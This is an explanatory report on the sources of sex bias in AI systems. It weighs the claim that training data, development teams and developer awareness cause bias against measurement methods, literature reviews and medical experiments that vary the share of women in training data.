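# Sources of sex bias in AI systems: training data, development teams and awareness of bias

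## What is sex bias in an AI system, and how is it measured?

Sex bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic difference in how well the system works for women and men, or in how it treats or portrays them. It can disadvantage either sex. Researchers have looked for it in software for tasks such as reading X-rays, summarising care records and screening job applicants. People often attribute it to biased training data, development teams made up mostly of one kind of person, and developers who do not think about bias when they design a model. Judging this explanation requires some knowledge of how developers build models, what datasets record about sex, and how researchers measure differences between women and men.

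### How developers build a model

Most current AI systems rely on machine learning. Developers do not write out the rules for recognising pneumonia. They give a program many chest X-rays with the right answers attached, and the program finds patterns that link the two. The product is a model. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, divide this work into stages and point out that people make choices at every one. For a diagnostic model, the stages and choices are roughly these:

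1. **Choose a problem.** Someone decides what the model should predict, and for which patients.
2. **Gather examples.** Developers collect records or reuse an existing dataset. The choice of hospital, years and type of patient settles who is in it.
3. **Label them.** Every example needs an answer, and developers often accept a stand-in. The painkillers that a doctor prescribed may stand in for the pain that the patient felt.
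4. **Train.** The program adjusts the model until its answers fit the labels. Developers pick the type of model and the measure of success.
5. **Set a threshold.** Many models produce a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide which scores count as "yes".
6. **Test.** Developers run the model on examples that they held back from training. They choose whose examples those are and which results to report.
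7. **Deploy.** Doctors or employers start to use the model, sometimes on people quite unlike those in the training data.

The stage at which a fault arose matters because a remedy for one fault may not fix another. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical colleagues. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds images of women until there are as many as there are of men, and the detector improves for women. Her co-worker has a hiring model that rarely rates women as suitable. He also adds more data on women, but the model does not improve, because its labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones.

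### What datasets record about sex and gender

Sex is a set of biological attributes, such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive anatomy. Gender covers socially constructed roles, behaviours and identities. Buslón, Cortés and colleagues (2023), in *Raising awareness of sex and gender bias in artificial intelligence and health*, take these definitions from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, and most of the medical literature uses similar ones.

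Datasets seldom record sex and gender separately. According to *Gender harmony*, a proposal for better standards in health records, many systems have a single field with a name such as "Birth Sex", "Administrative Gender" or simply "Sex". Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, checked 821 tools on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators. Of these, 84 asked for sex or gender, and all 84 offered exactly two options. In 16 of them the label did not match the options, usually because the tool asked for "gender" and offered "male" and "female". Of the 70 underlying studies that reported sex or gender, 55 had taken it from health records and only 13 had asked the patients.

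A reported "sex difference" is therefore usually a difference between two values of an administrative field. It cannot separate the effects of biology from those of social treatment, and it provides little information about transgender or intersex people. Studies often report neither sex nor gender. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covers 268 studies, of which 122 reported sex and 35 reported gender, so at least 111 reported neither.

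The balance of women and men in a dataset can also shift unintentionally. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Women account for 52.2% of its hospital admissions but only 44.2% of its intensive care admissions. A developer who uses only the intensive care records starts with fewer women than men.

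### Three kinds of sex bias

One kind of sex bias is unequal accuracy for women and men. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose commercial models on chest X-rays from equal numbers of women and men. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly ruled out an enlarged heart in 49.3% of the men without the condition and 40.5% of the women without it, so false alarms were more common among women. Most of the other gaps in the study were small, and many could have been due to chance.

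AI systems are sometimes more accurate for women than for men. In *Prediction of Aortic Stenosis Progression Using Artificial Intelligence*, a model that predicts how a heart valve disease will progress was right for 86% of women and 80% of men. *Evaluating sex bias in artificial intelligence-based echocardiographic analysis*, a study of heart ultrasound software, reports no significant difference between the sexes on five of seven measurements. Of the other two, one had larger errors in men and one had larger errors in women.

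A system can also treat people differently when only their sex differs. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, had language models summarise notes about older people in London, once as written and once with the gender switched. From one pair of notes, Google's Gemma model described a 78-year-old man "with a complex medical history" and a 78-year-old lady "living alone in a town house".

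The last kind is stereotyped output, in which a system causes harm by how it portrays women or men in general. Suresh and Guttag use the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Search results with 5% women would have matched that share but also reinforced a stereotype. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Because there is no correct answer to count errors against, anyone who measures this kind of bias must first choose and defend a benchmark, such as the current workforce or an even split.

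### Measuring a gap in accuracy

The false negative rate is the share of people with a condition whom the model wrongly clears. Many medical papers report its complement, sensitivity, which is the share whom the model catches. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly clears. All three rates depend on the threshold.

AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on a threshold and is convenient for comparing models, but it can make them look better than they are. In the X-ray test by Haupt and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.836 for fluid in the lungs, the highest of the three models. Its sensitivity was only 0.043, so it caught about 32 of 750 cases. The model ranked sick patients above healthy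 ones fairly well but answered "absent" for nearly everyone. A model could likewise have the same AUC for both sexes but very different false negative rates.

Whether an attempt to reduce sex bias counts as a success can depend on the measure used. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* reports an attempt to correct a pneumonia detector that raised more false alarms in women. The gap in specificity shrank from 7.3 to 2.5 percentage points. The gap in sensitivity, which also favoured men, grew from 2.0 to 5.6 points, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

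Pooling women and men hides gaps altogether. Suppose that a model misses 10% of diseased men and 25% of diseased women, and that its developers test it on 180 diseased men and 20 diseased women:

| | Diseased people tested | Missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| Women | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Everyone | 200 | 23 | 11.5% |

The pooled rate of 11.5% is close to the men's rate because nine in ten of the people tested were men. With 100 of each sex, the same model would miss 35 of 200, or 17.5%. Splitting the results by sex reveals the gap, but 20 women are too few to confirm it. Five misses among 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%, so this test could not establish that the model is worse for women.

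### When an unequal result is not an error

Some diseases are more common in one sex than the other. *Real-World Validation of an AI-Based Opportunistic Osteoporosis Risk Stratification Tool* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Taiwanese survey that found osteoporosis, a loss of bone density, in 41% of women over 50 and 23% of men. A model that flags more women than men for osteoporosis may therefore be accurate rather than biased.

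Different disease rates can also make a measure differ between the sexes even when the model works equally well for both. Suppose a hypothetical test catches 75% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 20% of those without it. Among 1,000 women, of whom 400 are ill, it flags 300 correctly and 120 wrongly, so 71% of the flagged women are ill. Among 1,000 men, of whom 200 are ill, it flags 150 correctly and 160 wrongly, so 48% of the flagged men are ill.

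Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real product that estimates bone density from chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was about 74–75% in both sexes, but 83% of the women it flagged had osteoporosis, compared with 60% of the men. The researchers attributed this gap mainly to the lower rate of osteoporosis in men. They had also used a looser cutoff for men, which would usually add false alarms.

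*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that even the best possible model, trained on plentiful and representative data, will not in general perform equally well for groups that differ in their disease rates or symptoms. Of the six kinds of group difference the paper examines, only one guarantees equal false negative rates, which is when the groups differ solely in how common the disease is and the model does not use group membership. Interpreting a performance gap therefore requires an assumption about its cause. If the data come from a skewed sample, the comparison may be invalid unless the researcher knows how the skew arose. Whatever its cause, a gap can still harm the patients for whom the model performs worse.

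### Counterfactual audits

Comparing women with men risks comparing people who also differ in other ways. A counterfactual audit avoids this by changing only a person's stated sex in the input and recording how the output changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies this method to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, using 48,048 pairs of job profiles that match except for a male or female name.

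In Rickman's study of care notes, a language model rewrote each note for the other gender. Rickman removed notes that would no longer make sense, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy, and kept only pairs that matched sentence by sentence. Four models then summarised the remaining 617 pairs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Gemma used the word "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Invented diagnoses were very rare, so these gaps arose mostly because Gemma left out women's problems. The results apply to the 2024 versions of both models.

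A language model may answer the same question differently on a second run, so when an audit changes the sex of the person in a prompt, some answers will change even if sex plays no part. Young and Matthews (2026) measured this "noise floor" in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. They gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and varied only the patient's race and sex. One small model, Ministral 3, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.1% of repeat runs of an identical prompt. When the patient's identity also changed, the figure was 18.8%. An auditor who published only the second figure would have reported a large bias that was almost entirely noise. Across the models, women's pain ratings were not consistently higher or lower than men's. The opioid results were less precise, and the first of the two studies could not exclude differences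 of about 20 percentage points.

The way a question is presented can also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models applications for jobs, loans and medical triage under names that signalled race and gender. None of their 36 planned demographic contrasts was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured, or larger. When identical applications were presented side by side, the models always ranked them as equal and usually identified the exercise as a test of fairness. Equal rankings under those conditions are poor evidence that a model has no bias in ordinary use.

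### What it takes to show a source of bias

A counterfactual audit is an experiment on a finished model. It can show that stated sex alters the output, but not how the model came to behave that way, since skewed data and a careless design choice could produce the same result. To show that something is a source of bias, a researcher has to change that factor, hold the rest fixed and see whether the difference in outputs between the sexes changes.

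To test the effect of training data, a researcher trains the same type of model several times on datasets of the same size, from the same hospitals and with the same labelling, but with different shares of women, and then tests every version on the same people. When the engineer with the smile detector added images of women, she raised both their share and the total number of images, so either could explain the improvement. To test the effect of teams and awareness, a researcher gives the same task and data to different groups of developers, preferably assigned at random. If the gap stays the same, that is evidence against that factor as a cause, provided that the experiment was large enough to detect a change.

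Correlation is weaker evidence, as the osteoporosis product shows. Its developers trained it on a population that was 78% female, and its AUC in the original validation was 0.948. Tu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.854 at a veterans' hospital where 72% of the patients were men, and they name the reversed sex mix as the likely main reason. But the patients and the years also differed, and the AUC among women at the new hospital was only 0.849. If the extra men explained the drop, the model should have done about as well on women as before.

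Expert opinion is weaker evidence still, though hypotheses often start there. The proposals that Buslón and colleagues gathered from 58 experts at two workshops in 2021 included more inclusive development teams. In a 2023 review, *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues attribute inaccurate heart risk estimates for women to algorithms trained mainly on data from men. Neither group trained a model on different data or compared development teams.

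## Where does the three-source account come from, and what does it claim?

The three-source account explains sex bias in AI systems in terms of training data, development teams and awareness of bias. It took shape in a short position paper and several literature reviews published between 2018 and 2023. Researchers were already sorting bias by origin in 1996, when Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias in computer systems: preexisting bias, which comes from society; technical bias, which comes from the design and limits of the technology; and emergent bias, which appears once people use the system. None of these categories is specifically about the make-up of the development team.

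### From a workshop paper to literature reviews

Leavy (2018) combined the three ideas in *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a three-page paper for a workshop on gender equality in software engineering. She argues that men design most AI systems, that these systems learn from text full of stereotypes, and that researchers who try to remove the stereotypes overlook decades of feminist work on language. Developers who knew this work could look for bias in a text before training a model on it.

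Leavy's evidence about text is fairly concrete. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, "Mr" occurs more often than "Mrs", "Miss" and "Ms" combined. In a study of business writing, "Mr" made up 93.5% of these titles. A study of 3.5 million British newspaper articles found men in 49% of top stories and women in 18%. Leavy suggests a quota to balance the training text but does not test how much it would change a model's output.

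Her evidence about teams is thinner. She observes that most AI developers are men, while the leading researchers on AI bias are mostly women, naming Kate Crawford, Fei-Fei Li and Joy Buolamwini. She infers that people whom bias may harm are more likely to notice it and try to fix it. Three examples do not establish that most leading bias researchers are women, and even a full count of who studies bias would not show whether mixed teams build less biased systems.

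In *Gender Bias in AI*, Nadeem, Abedin and Marjanovic (2020) reviewed 34 papers and sorted the causes of bias those papers mentioned into five themes. The three most discussed were a lack of diversity in training data and developers, bias in society, and bias that programmers consciously or unconsciously put into the data. The other two were economic factors and biased behaviour and decisions.

Two years later, the same researchers published a more systematic review, *Gender bias in AI-based decision-making systems* (Nadeem, Marjanovic and Abedin, 2022). They searched Scopus for work from 2010 to 2020 and narrowed 6,024 articles to 31. Their six factors are biased training datasets, a lack of gender diversity in development teams, gender stereotyping, the tendency of AI to amplify existing bias, a lack of regulation, and "contextual and other factors". They include developers' limited awareness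 among the contextual factors.

Hall and Ellis (2023), in *A systematic review of socio-technical gender bias in AI algorithms*, come closest to the full three-source account. They looked for social causes of gender bias and report that researchers blame training datasets and algorithm design equally. Within design, researchers most often named a lack of diversity in development teams (43%) and a lack of awareness of bias (36%).

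The account is therefore a selection from longer lists. It omits bias in society, weak regulation and economic factors, although some of these may matter a good deal. Economic factors can be hard to separate from the influence of development teams. Lambrecht and Tucker found that fewer women than men saw adverts for jobs in science and technology. The 2022 review by Nadeem and colleagues cites their study in its discussion of male-dominated teams, but its table of causes lists the study under algorithms that optimise cost-effectiveness. If women's attention costs advertisers more than men's, an algorithm that buys the cheapest views will show an advert to fewer women, regardless of who wrote the algorithm.

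In medicine, Buslón and colleagues collected proposals from 58 experts that covered similar topics. They sorted the proposals into four categories (lack of data, social impact and awareness, AI biases, and regulation) and put inclusive development teams under AI biases. "Awareness" had a wider meaning here than in the other reviews, covering school campaigns, university courses and work with media influencers, as well as training for people who build AI systems. Educating the public might create pressure for better systems, but it differs from telling a developer to check a model's results by sex. Buslón and colleagues acknowledge that their events had limited reach and may have produced skewed perspectives.

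### What the reviews count

These reviews count how often authors mention a cause. Even if authors in half of the papers name training data as a cause, training data may not produce half of the bias. Authors may name a cause because they have measured its effect, because it seems plausible, or because earlier authors did.

Hall and Ellis report in their abstract that social solutions included more diverse development teams (30%) and greater awareness (23%). These are shares of the solutions that concern algorithm design, which made up 57% of all the social solutions, so they come to about 17% and 13% of the total. The percentages for causes are also shares of a subset. If design accounts for half of the causes and team diversity for 43% of that half, team diversity makes up roughly 21% of the total. A lack of diversity in datasets accounts for 85% of the other half, or about 42% of the total.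 Authors thus blamed the make-up of datasets about twice as often as the make-up of teams.

The selection of papers also affects the result. Hall and Ellis found 177 relevant papers, set aside 112 as purely technical and analysed 64, including some that they found through reference lists. They coded only 31 of the 64 as discussing causes. Most experiments that change the data or the model and measure the effect are probably in technical papers, so an equal split between data and design in the remaining papers is weak evidence about the literature as a whole.

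Hall and Ellis do not report how many of their papers were empirical. Nadeem and colleagues do so in their 2022 review:

| Type of paper | Share of the 31 papers |
|---|---|
| Conceptual papers and essays | 45% |
| Design science (building a tool or method) | 23% |
| Literature reviews | 16% |
| Empirical case studies | 10% |
| Empirical surveys | 6% |

Only five papers (16%) count as empirical, and the labels are applied loosely. One of the two "empirical surveys" is an introductory survey of the research literature by Ntoutsi and colleagues. Lambrecht and Tucker's study of job adverts, which has "an empirical study" in its title, appears under design science.

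The support for the three sources is also uneven. The 2022 review's table of causes cites 21 of the 31 papers for poor data-gathering practices, and these include papers of every type. It cites five papers for the lack of gender diversity in teams and the technology sector, and two for developers' lack of awareness of sensitive features. The reviewers classify all the papers in these last two groups as conceptual papers or essays. Nadeem and colleagues nevertheless write that the literature "confirms" that male-dominated teams may produce biased systems. They are more cautious about remedies, and say that their four propositions for reducing bias still need empirical testing.

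The 2020 review has a similar imbalance, which is hard to see because the review combines "training data and developers" into one theme. Its table cites 16 works for biased training data and only five for a lack of culturally diverse developers and data. One of the five, by Terrell and colleagues, examined whether open-source software projects accept code from women as readily as code from men, and did not measure bias in an AI system.

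Some of the agreement between the reviews is repetition, because they cite some of the same works. Both the 2022 review and Hall and Ellis support the claim about development teams with Johnson's law journal article, *Automating the Risk of Bias*. The 2020 review includes Leavy's position paper, which Hall and Ellis cite when they recommend more support for women's careers in AI. Hall and Ellis cite a single field experiment, by Cowgill and colleagues, as empirical support for the claims about data and teams.

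### Three causal claims

A list of factors is hard to prove wrong. Each factor becomes testable when someone states how it produces bias and what should happen if that factor changes.

The training data claim is that skewed or mislabelled examples make a model work worse for one sex. For skewed data, the mechanism follows from how training works. The training program adjusts the model to make its average error on the examples as small as possible. If women make up a share *p* of the examples, then:

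average error = *p* × (error for women) + (1 − *p*) × (error for men)

Suppose that *p*, the share of women in the data, is 0.1. Reducing men's error by one percentage point lowers the average error by 0.9 points, but the same improvement for women lowers it by only 0.1 points. When the model cannot fit both sexes equally well, fitting men better therefore lowers the average error more. The program also has fewer examples from which to learn any signs of disease that are specific to women. Both problems can occur even when the data are an accurate sample. Suresh and Guttag note in their 2019 paper that a model is likely to be less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of the population, because an accurate sample still contains few examples from that group.

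The prediction is that, if the total number of training examples stays fixed, raising the share of women should narrow a gap that disadvantages women, and raising the share of men should narrow a gap that disadvantages men. This could easily turn out to be wrong. If a disease looks the same in both sexes, a model can learn its signs from men and apply them to women, so the imbalance should matter little.

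If the data are mislabelled, correcting the labels should narrow the gap, but adding more women with the same faulty labels should not. The reviews tend to merge this problem with the underrepresentation of women. Hall and Ellis, for instance, illustrate "lack of diversity in datasets" with a passage about data that capture social inequalities and discriminatory attitudes. A dataset can have that fault even if it contains equal numbers of women and men.

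The three-source account claims that homogeneous development teams build more biased systems than mixed teams do. Hall and Ellis quote Avellan and colleagues, who argue that members of a homogeneous team share blind spots and carry them into the design. If so, mixed teams should produce smaller gaps than single-sex teams when both have the same task and resources. If the gaps are equally large, the claim is wrong, at least for that task.

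Leavy suggests a different mechanism for the team claim, in which women are more likely to notice bias against women because it may harm them. The two mechanisms lead to different expectations about all-female teams. If the problem is shared blind spots, an all-female team should have them too, perhaps about men, and a mixed team should do better. If the mechanism is personal exposure to harm, an all-female team should be at least as good as a mixed one at preventing bias against women. Comparing only all-male teams with mixed teams cannot show which mechanism is responsible.

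The awareness claim is that developers build biased systems because they do not think about bias while designing them. On this view, developers who know about the problem would compare results for women and men, question their labels and choose their data more carefully. If researchers told a random half of a group of developers about sex bias, that half would then build models with smaller gaps between the sexes.

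This prediction assumes that developers who learn about bias will act on it and will choose the right remedy. They may change nothing, because they lack time or because nobody rewards the extra work. They may also choose the wrong remedy, as the developer of the hiring model in Suresh and Guttag's example did when he collected more data with the same prejudiced labels.

### How the claims overlap

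The three sources overlap in practice because people choose the data. Leavy expects diverse teams to help partly through "improved assessment of training data". The 2022 review by Nadeem and colleagues lists programmers' conscious and unconscious bias as a form of biased training data, although it has a separate category for development teams. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* divides algorithmic bias into human-induced and data-induced bias. Its examples of human-induced bias include data labelling and the handling of noisy data, so a mislabelled X-ray could go in either category.

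Awareness may also be how team composition affects bias. Hall and Ellis cite Ntoutsi and colleagues, who attribute some biases to teams not knowing which categories of people they need to distinguish, and give a lack of diversity as one reason for this. On that view, a mixed team is more likely to think about sex differences, so it chooses or checks its data differently, and the model then has a smaller gap between the sexes.

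If the chain is correct, adding up the effects of the three sources would count some of the same bias more than once. The remedies would also be partly interchangeable. A short training course might help an all-male team as much as adding women to it, or a mandatory check of results by sex might make both unnecessary. If team composition works in some other way, such as by affecting who feels able to object, a course would not replace changing the team's composition.

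The overlap between the sources also complicates experiments. Giving every team the same data makes the comparison cleaner, but it prevents teams from choosing better data, which may be the main way they differ. Such an experiment could find no difference between teams even if diverse teams build better systems in ordinary work. Letting each team collect its own data would allow for this effect, but the researcher would then need to record what each team chose in order to explain any difference. A study that compares only teams with equal awareness of bias will also miss any effect that team composition has through awareness.

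### Sorting harms by stage of development

Other researchers classify bias without any reference to teams. According to *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of biased advice in hiring, Danks and London identified five sources of algorithmic bias, which Tal and colleagues later grouped into three classes, one of them data bias. The most detailed alternative comes from Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, a revision of their 2019 paper. They sort harms by the stage of development at which they arise:

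| Source of harm | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data accurately reflect an unequal world | A language model associates "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
| Representation bias | The data contain too few people of some kind | A heart attack detector learns from few women who had heart attacks |
| Measurement bias | A recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real thing | A diagnosis stands in for a disease that doctors often miss in one group |
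| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups that need different treatment | The same disease progresses differently in women and men |
| Learning bias | A modelling choice widens a gap | A smaller model loses accuracy mainly on uncommon cases |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or the measure hides a problem | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it was not built to do | Courts use a prediction of future crime to help set the length of a sentence |

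The three-source account would put historical, representation and measurement bias together as "biased data". Suresh and Guttag object to this term because it treats data as a fixed object, separate from the process that produced them. The distinction has practical consequences, which they set out by describing development as a chain of functions:

- *s* draws a sample from the population.
- *r* and *t* turn people's real characteristics and outcomes into recorded features and labels.
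- *f* is the model, which predicts the recorded labels from the recorded features.
- *k* measures how well the model performs.
- *h* turns the model's output into a decision in the real world.

Collecting records on more women changes only *s*, which can correct representation bias. It will not correct measurement bias, such as the prejudiced ratings in the hiring example, because the new records pass through the same *r* and *t* as the old ones. Historical bias lies in the population itself, so a larger sample will reproduce it. Developers may be able to offset historical bias by sampling some groups more heavily, but the data will then no longer match the world.

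The last four rows of the table show what the three sources leave out. Aggregation bias can occur even with plentiful data and correct labels, if the developers assume that a symptom means the same thing in everyone. Evaluation bias allows a poor model to pass its tests and encourages others to build similar ones, though it does not make the model itself worse. Deployment bias can arise after the developers finish, when a doctor, judge or recruiter relies on the output in a way that nobody tested. A supporter of the three-source account could attribute all of these to unaware developers, but that explanation would cover almost any mistake and be very hard to test.

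Suresh and Guttag's scheme identifies where a harm arose but does much less to explain why someone made the choice that led to it. The three-source account offers two possible explanations: the developers were too similar to each other, or they did not think about bias. A researcher could combine the two approaches by comparing mixed and single-sex teams and recording what each team did at every stage. This would show whether the teams chose different labels, for example, or only tested their models differently.

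### Bias from the design of the model

Suresh and Guttag added learning bias to their 2019 scheme in 2021. They credited Hooker, who argued that year that a model's design can contribute to bias beyond what is in the data. Even an apparently neutral technical goal can have this effect.

One such goal is a compact model that can run on a phone or other small device. Developers can shrink a model by pruning it, or removing the parts that contribute least to its performance. A pruned model has less capacity, so it keeps what it has learned about the most frequent features and loses accuracy on uncommon ones. Hooker and colleagues reported in 2020 that pruning can widen accuracy gaps for under-represented groups. Privacy protection can have the same effect. Differential privacy is a training method that limits what a model can reveal about the people in its data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found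 in 2019 that it also reduces the influence of under-represented examples, which makes the model less accurate on them.

Hooker also questions how often developers can correct bias through the data alone. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, she argues that they would need to know in advance which characteristic leads to harm and have complete, reliable labels for it. Most people would think of checking for sex, but the labels can be unreliable because health records often have a single field for both sex and gender. Even when the labels are good, a model may rely on other information that indicates a person's sex.

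These findings make it harder to say how much of a gap is due to data. Suppose a full-sized model misses 10% of ill men and 12% of ill women, and a pruned version misses 11% of ill men and 18% of ill women. The gap has grown from 2 to 7 percentage points, although the data, the team and the team's awareness of bias are unchanged. Now suppose a pruned model trained on equal numbers of women and men misses 13% of each. The developers could remove most of the gap by keeping the full-sized model, or all of it by balancing the data. Most of the 7-point gap depends on the imbalance and the pruning together, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

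## Does the share of women in medical training data affect accuracy for women?

Raising the share of women in the training data improves accuracy for women in some medical tasks and makes little difference in others. The effect is clearest for X-rays, skin images, health records and motion sensors, and weakest for brain scans.

### How a shortage of women could lower accuracy

Training minimises average error, so a model trained mostly on men mainly fits the patterns found in men. This lowers accuracy for women only when the signs of disease differ between the sexes.

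The share of women in training data could plausibly affect accuracy on chest X-rays. Breast tissue adds density to the image, as do some lung diseases. A model may confuse the two if its training data includes too few women for it to learn the difference.

The type of model should matter too. A neural network learns which features of an image to use, so it may rely on features that work only for the majority. A simpler model that uses a few measurements chosen by experts is less able to do this.

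### The chest X-ray experiment

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran the founding experiment, reported in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They used two public datasets, NIH ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images) and CheXpert (224,316 images). Both record each patient's sex and chest conditions.

The researchers built training sets in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They kept the number of images constant within each dataset (48,568 for NIH and 27,147 for CheXpert). They also gave women and men the same number of images of each disease, so that training sets with fewer women would not also have fewer images of, say, pneumonia. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections and tested every model on women and men separately. Their main model was a DenseNet neural network,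 and they checked the results with two other designs, ResNet and Inception.

Models trained only on men had a lower AUC for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. This was true in both datasets and with all three designs. The intermediate mixtures are more relevant to ordinary practice. Training on balanced data worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. When one sex made up only 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex across the 14 diseases was significantly lower than with balanced data.

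The total size, hospitals and labelling method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the mix of patients caused the change. However, Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, describe the loss of accuracy as not large. Women account for 43.5% of the NIH images and about 40% of CheXpert, so the unaltered datasets are much less skewed than most of the experimental ones. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports no significant sex difference in AUC for any of the models tested on either dataset, although false positive rates differed in 55 of the 117 models tested on CheXpert.

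Larrazabal and colleagues compared accuracy for women under two different mixtures of women and men in the training data. Their comparison shows that the mixture matters, but not that balanced data make a model equally accurate for both sexes. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) re-analysed the same X-ray datasets and found that models were not consistently more accurate for the sex that made up most of the training data.

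### Skin lesions and a lopsided effect

In the newest experiment of this kind, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones (*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*). They used seven training sets, in which women made up 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100% of the patients. Each set had about 3,500 images, half of them malignant, and equal numbers of patients above and below the age of 60. The researchers ran the experiment five times, and in each run they tested every model on the same balanced group of patients.

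The standard model was more accurate for men when they made up 75% or more of the training data, and about equally accurate for both sexes when the data was balanced. This matches the X-ray results. But the model was also equally accurate for both sexes when women made up 75% or even 95% of the data, so a 5% share was apparently enough for men but not for women. It was more accurate for women only when the data included no men.

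The simple account of the mechanism predicts a symmetrical effect, so it cannot fully explain this result. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the model relies too heavily on cues specific to men, such as hair density or skin texture, but they did not test this. They also ran no significance tests, because they had only five repetitions of each mixture. The pattern was weaker when they tested the models on smartphone photographs from Brazil and on another set of skin images from Italy.

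The researchers also tried two training methods designed to reduce bias, but neither helped much when men were the majority in the data. One required the model to predict the patient's sex as well as the diagnosis. When only 5% of the patients in the data were women, the model labelled almost every woman as a man. The method could not correct for differences between the sexes because the data included too few women for the model to learn those differences.

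The size of the dataset may explain why some commercial products do not show the same problem. Raumanns and colleagues cite a study by Sies and colleagues that found no significant difference in accuracy between the sexes for a skin cancer product trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men. A dataset that large can include tens of thousands of images of women even when most images are of men. This explanation is a hypothesis, since the product also differed from the experimental models in other ways.

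### Estimating the weight that a person is carrying

Differences in how people move can have the same effect as differences in how they look on a scan. Rahman, Lim and Chung (2025), in *Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Hand Load Estimation*, used data from 12 men and 10 women who walked along a corridor carrying boxes of 4.5, 13.6 or 22.7 kg. Body sensors recorded their movements, and models used these recordings to estimate the weight of the box. Employers could use such a system to identify workers at risk of injury.

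The researchers trained three conventional types of model on mixtures that ranged from 90% men to 90% women. With all three types, the error for each sex fell as that sex's share of the data rose. The largest gap in error was 1.49 kg, from a model trained on 90% men that made larger errors for women. That model looks up the most similar examples in its training data, which would explain its larger errors when few of those examples are women.

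Two of the three model types had their smallest gaps with balanced data. The third, a support vector machine, was still more accurate for women by 0.50 kg with balanced data, but had no significant gap when men made up 70% or 90% of the data. An even split therefore does not always give equal accuracy, perhaps because one sex is easier to predict. With only 22 participants, a few people with an unusual walk could also have shifted the results.

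### Liver cancer, and why training on one sex is an extreme test

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, worked with health records instead of images or sensors. Their neural network predicted which people with fatty liver disease would develop liver cancer within ten years. The researchers hid the last part of each patient's history, because it might contain signs that doctors already suspected cancer. With the last two years hidden, the average AUCs were:

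| Training data | AUC for women | AUC for men |
|---|---|---|
| Men only | 0.834 | 0.914 |
| Women only | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| Both sexes | 0.960 | 0.931 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that accuracy for women was 0.834 with a model trained on men and 0.927 with a model trained on women. This gap of 0.093 is the largest of the four they report for women. When they hid six months, one year or four years of records, the gaps were 0.047, 0.042 and 0.022 respectively. The model trained on women was more accurate in all four comparisons, but only 272 of the 220,838 patients in the study developed cancer, so each estimate is imprecise.

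This experiment tests an extreme case. A model trained only on men cannot learn signs specific to women, but almost every real medical dataset contains some women. The test can help show whether relevant differences between the sexes exist. If a model trained only on men worked just as well for women, a milder imbalance would probably do little harm. But a large loss of accuracy at 0% women does not imply a proportionate loss at 30% or 40%. In the X-ray experiment, accuracy for women was about as good with 50% women as with 100%, so the loss did not grow steadily as the share of women fell.

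### Brain scans

Brain scans provide the main evidence that the share of women may matter little. In *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling*, Elleaume, Vieira and colleagues (2026) studied models that, rather like growth charts, estimate the normal range of size or thickness for each part of the brain, adjusted for age and sex. Doctors could use these models to spot unusual shrinkage in a patient. The researchers trained them on groups of healthy people that ranged from ten women per man to ten men per woman.

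Errors were somewhat lower for whichever sex was more common in the training data, but the overall effect was small. Training on ten men per woman raised one standard measure of error by 0.17 standard deviations, and training on ten women per man raised it by 0.08. Training on too many younger people raised it by 1.32. Results were similar in a second dataset. The effect of sex balance may be small because the model receives each person's sex as an input and needs only a modest number of women to estimate how their brains differ on average.

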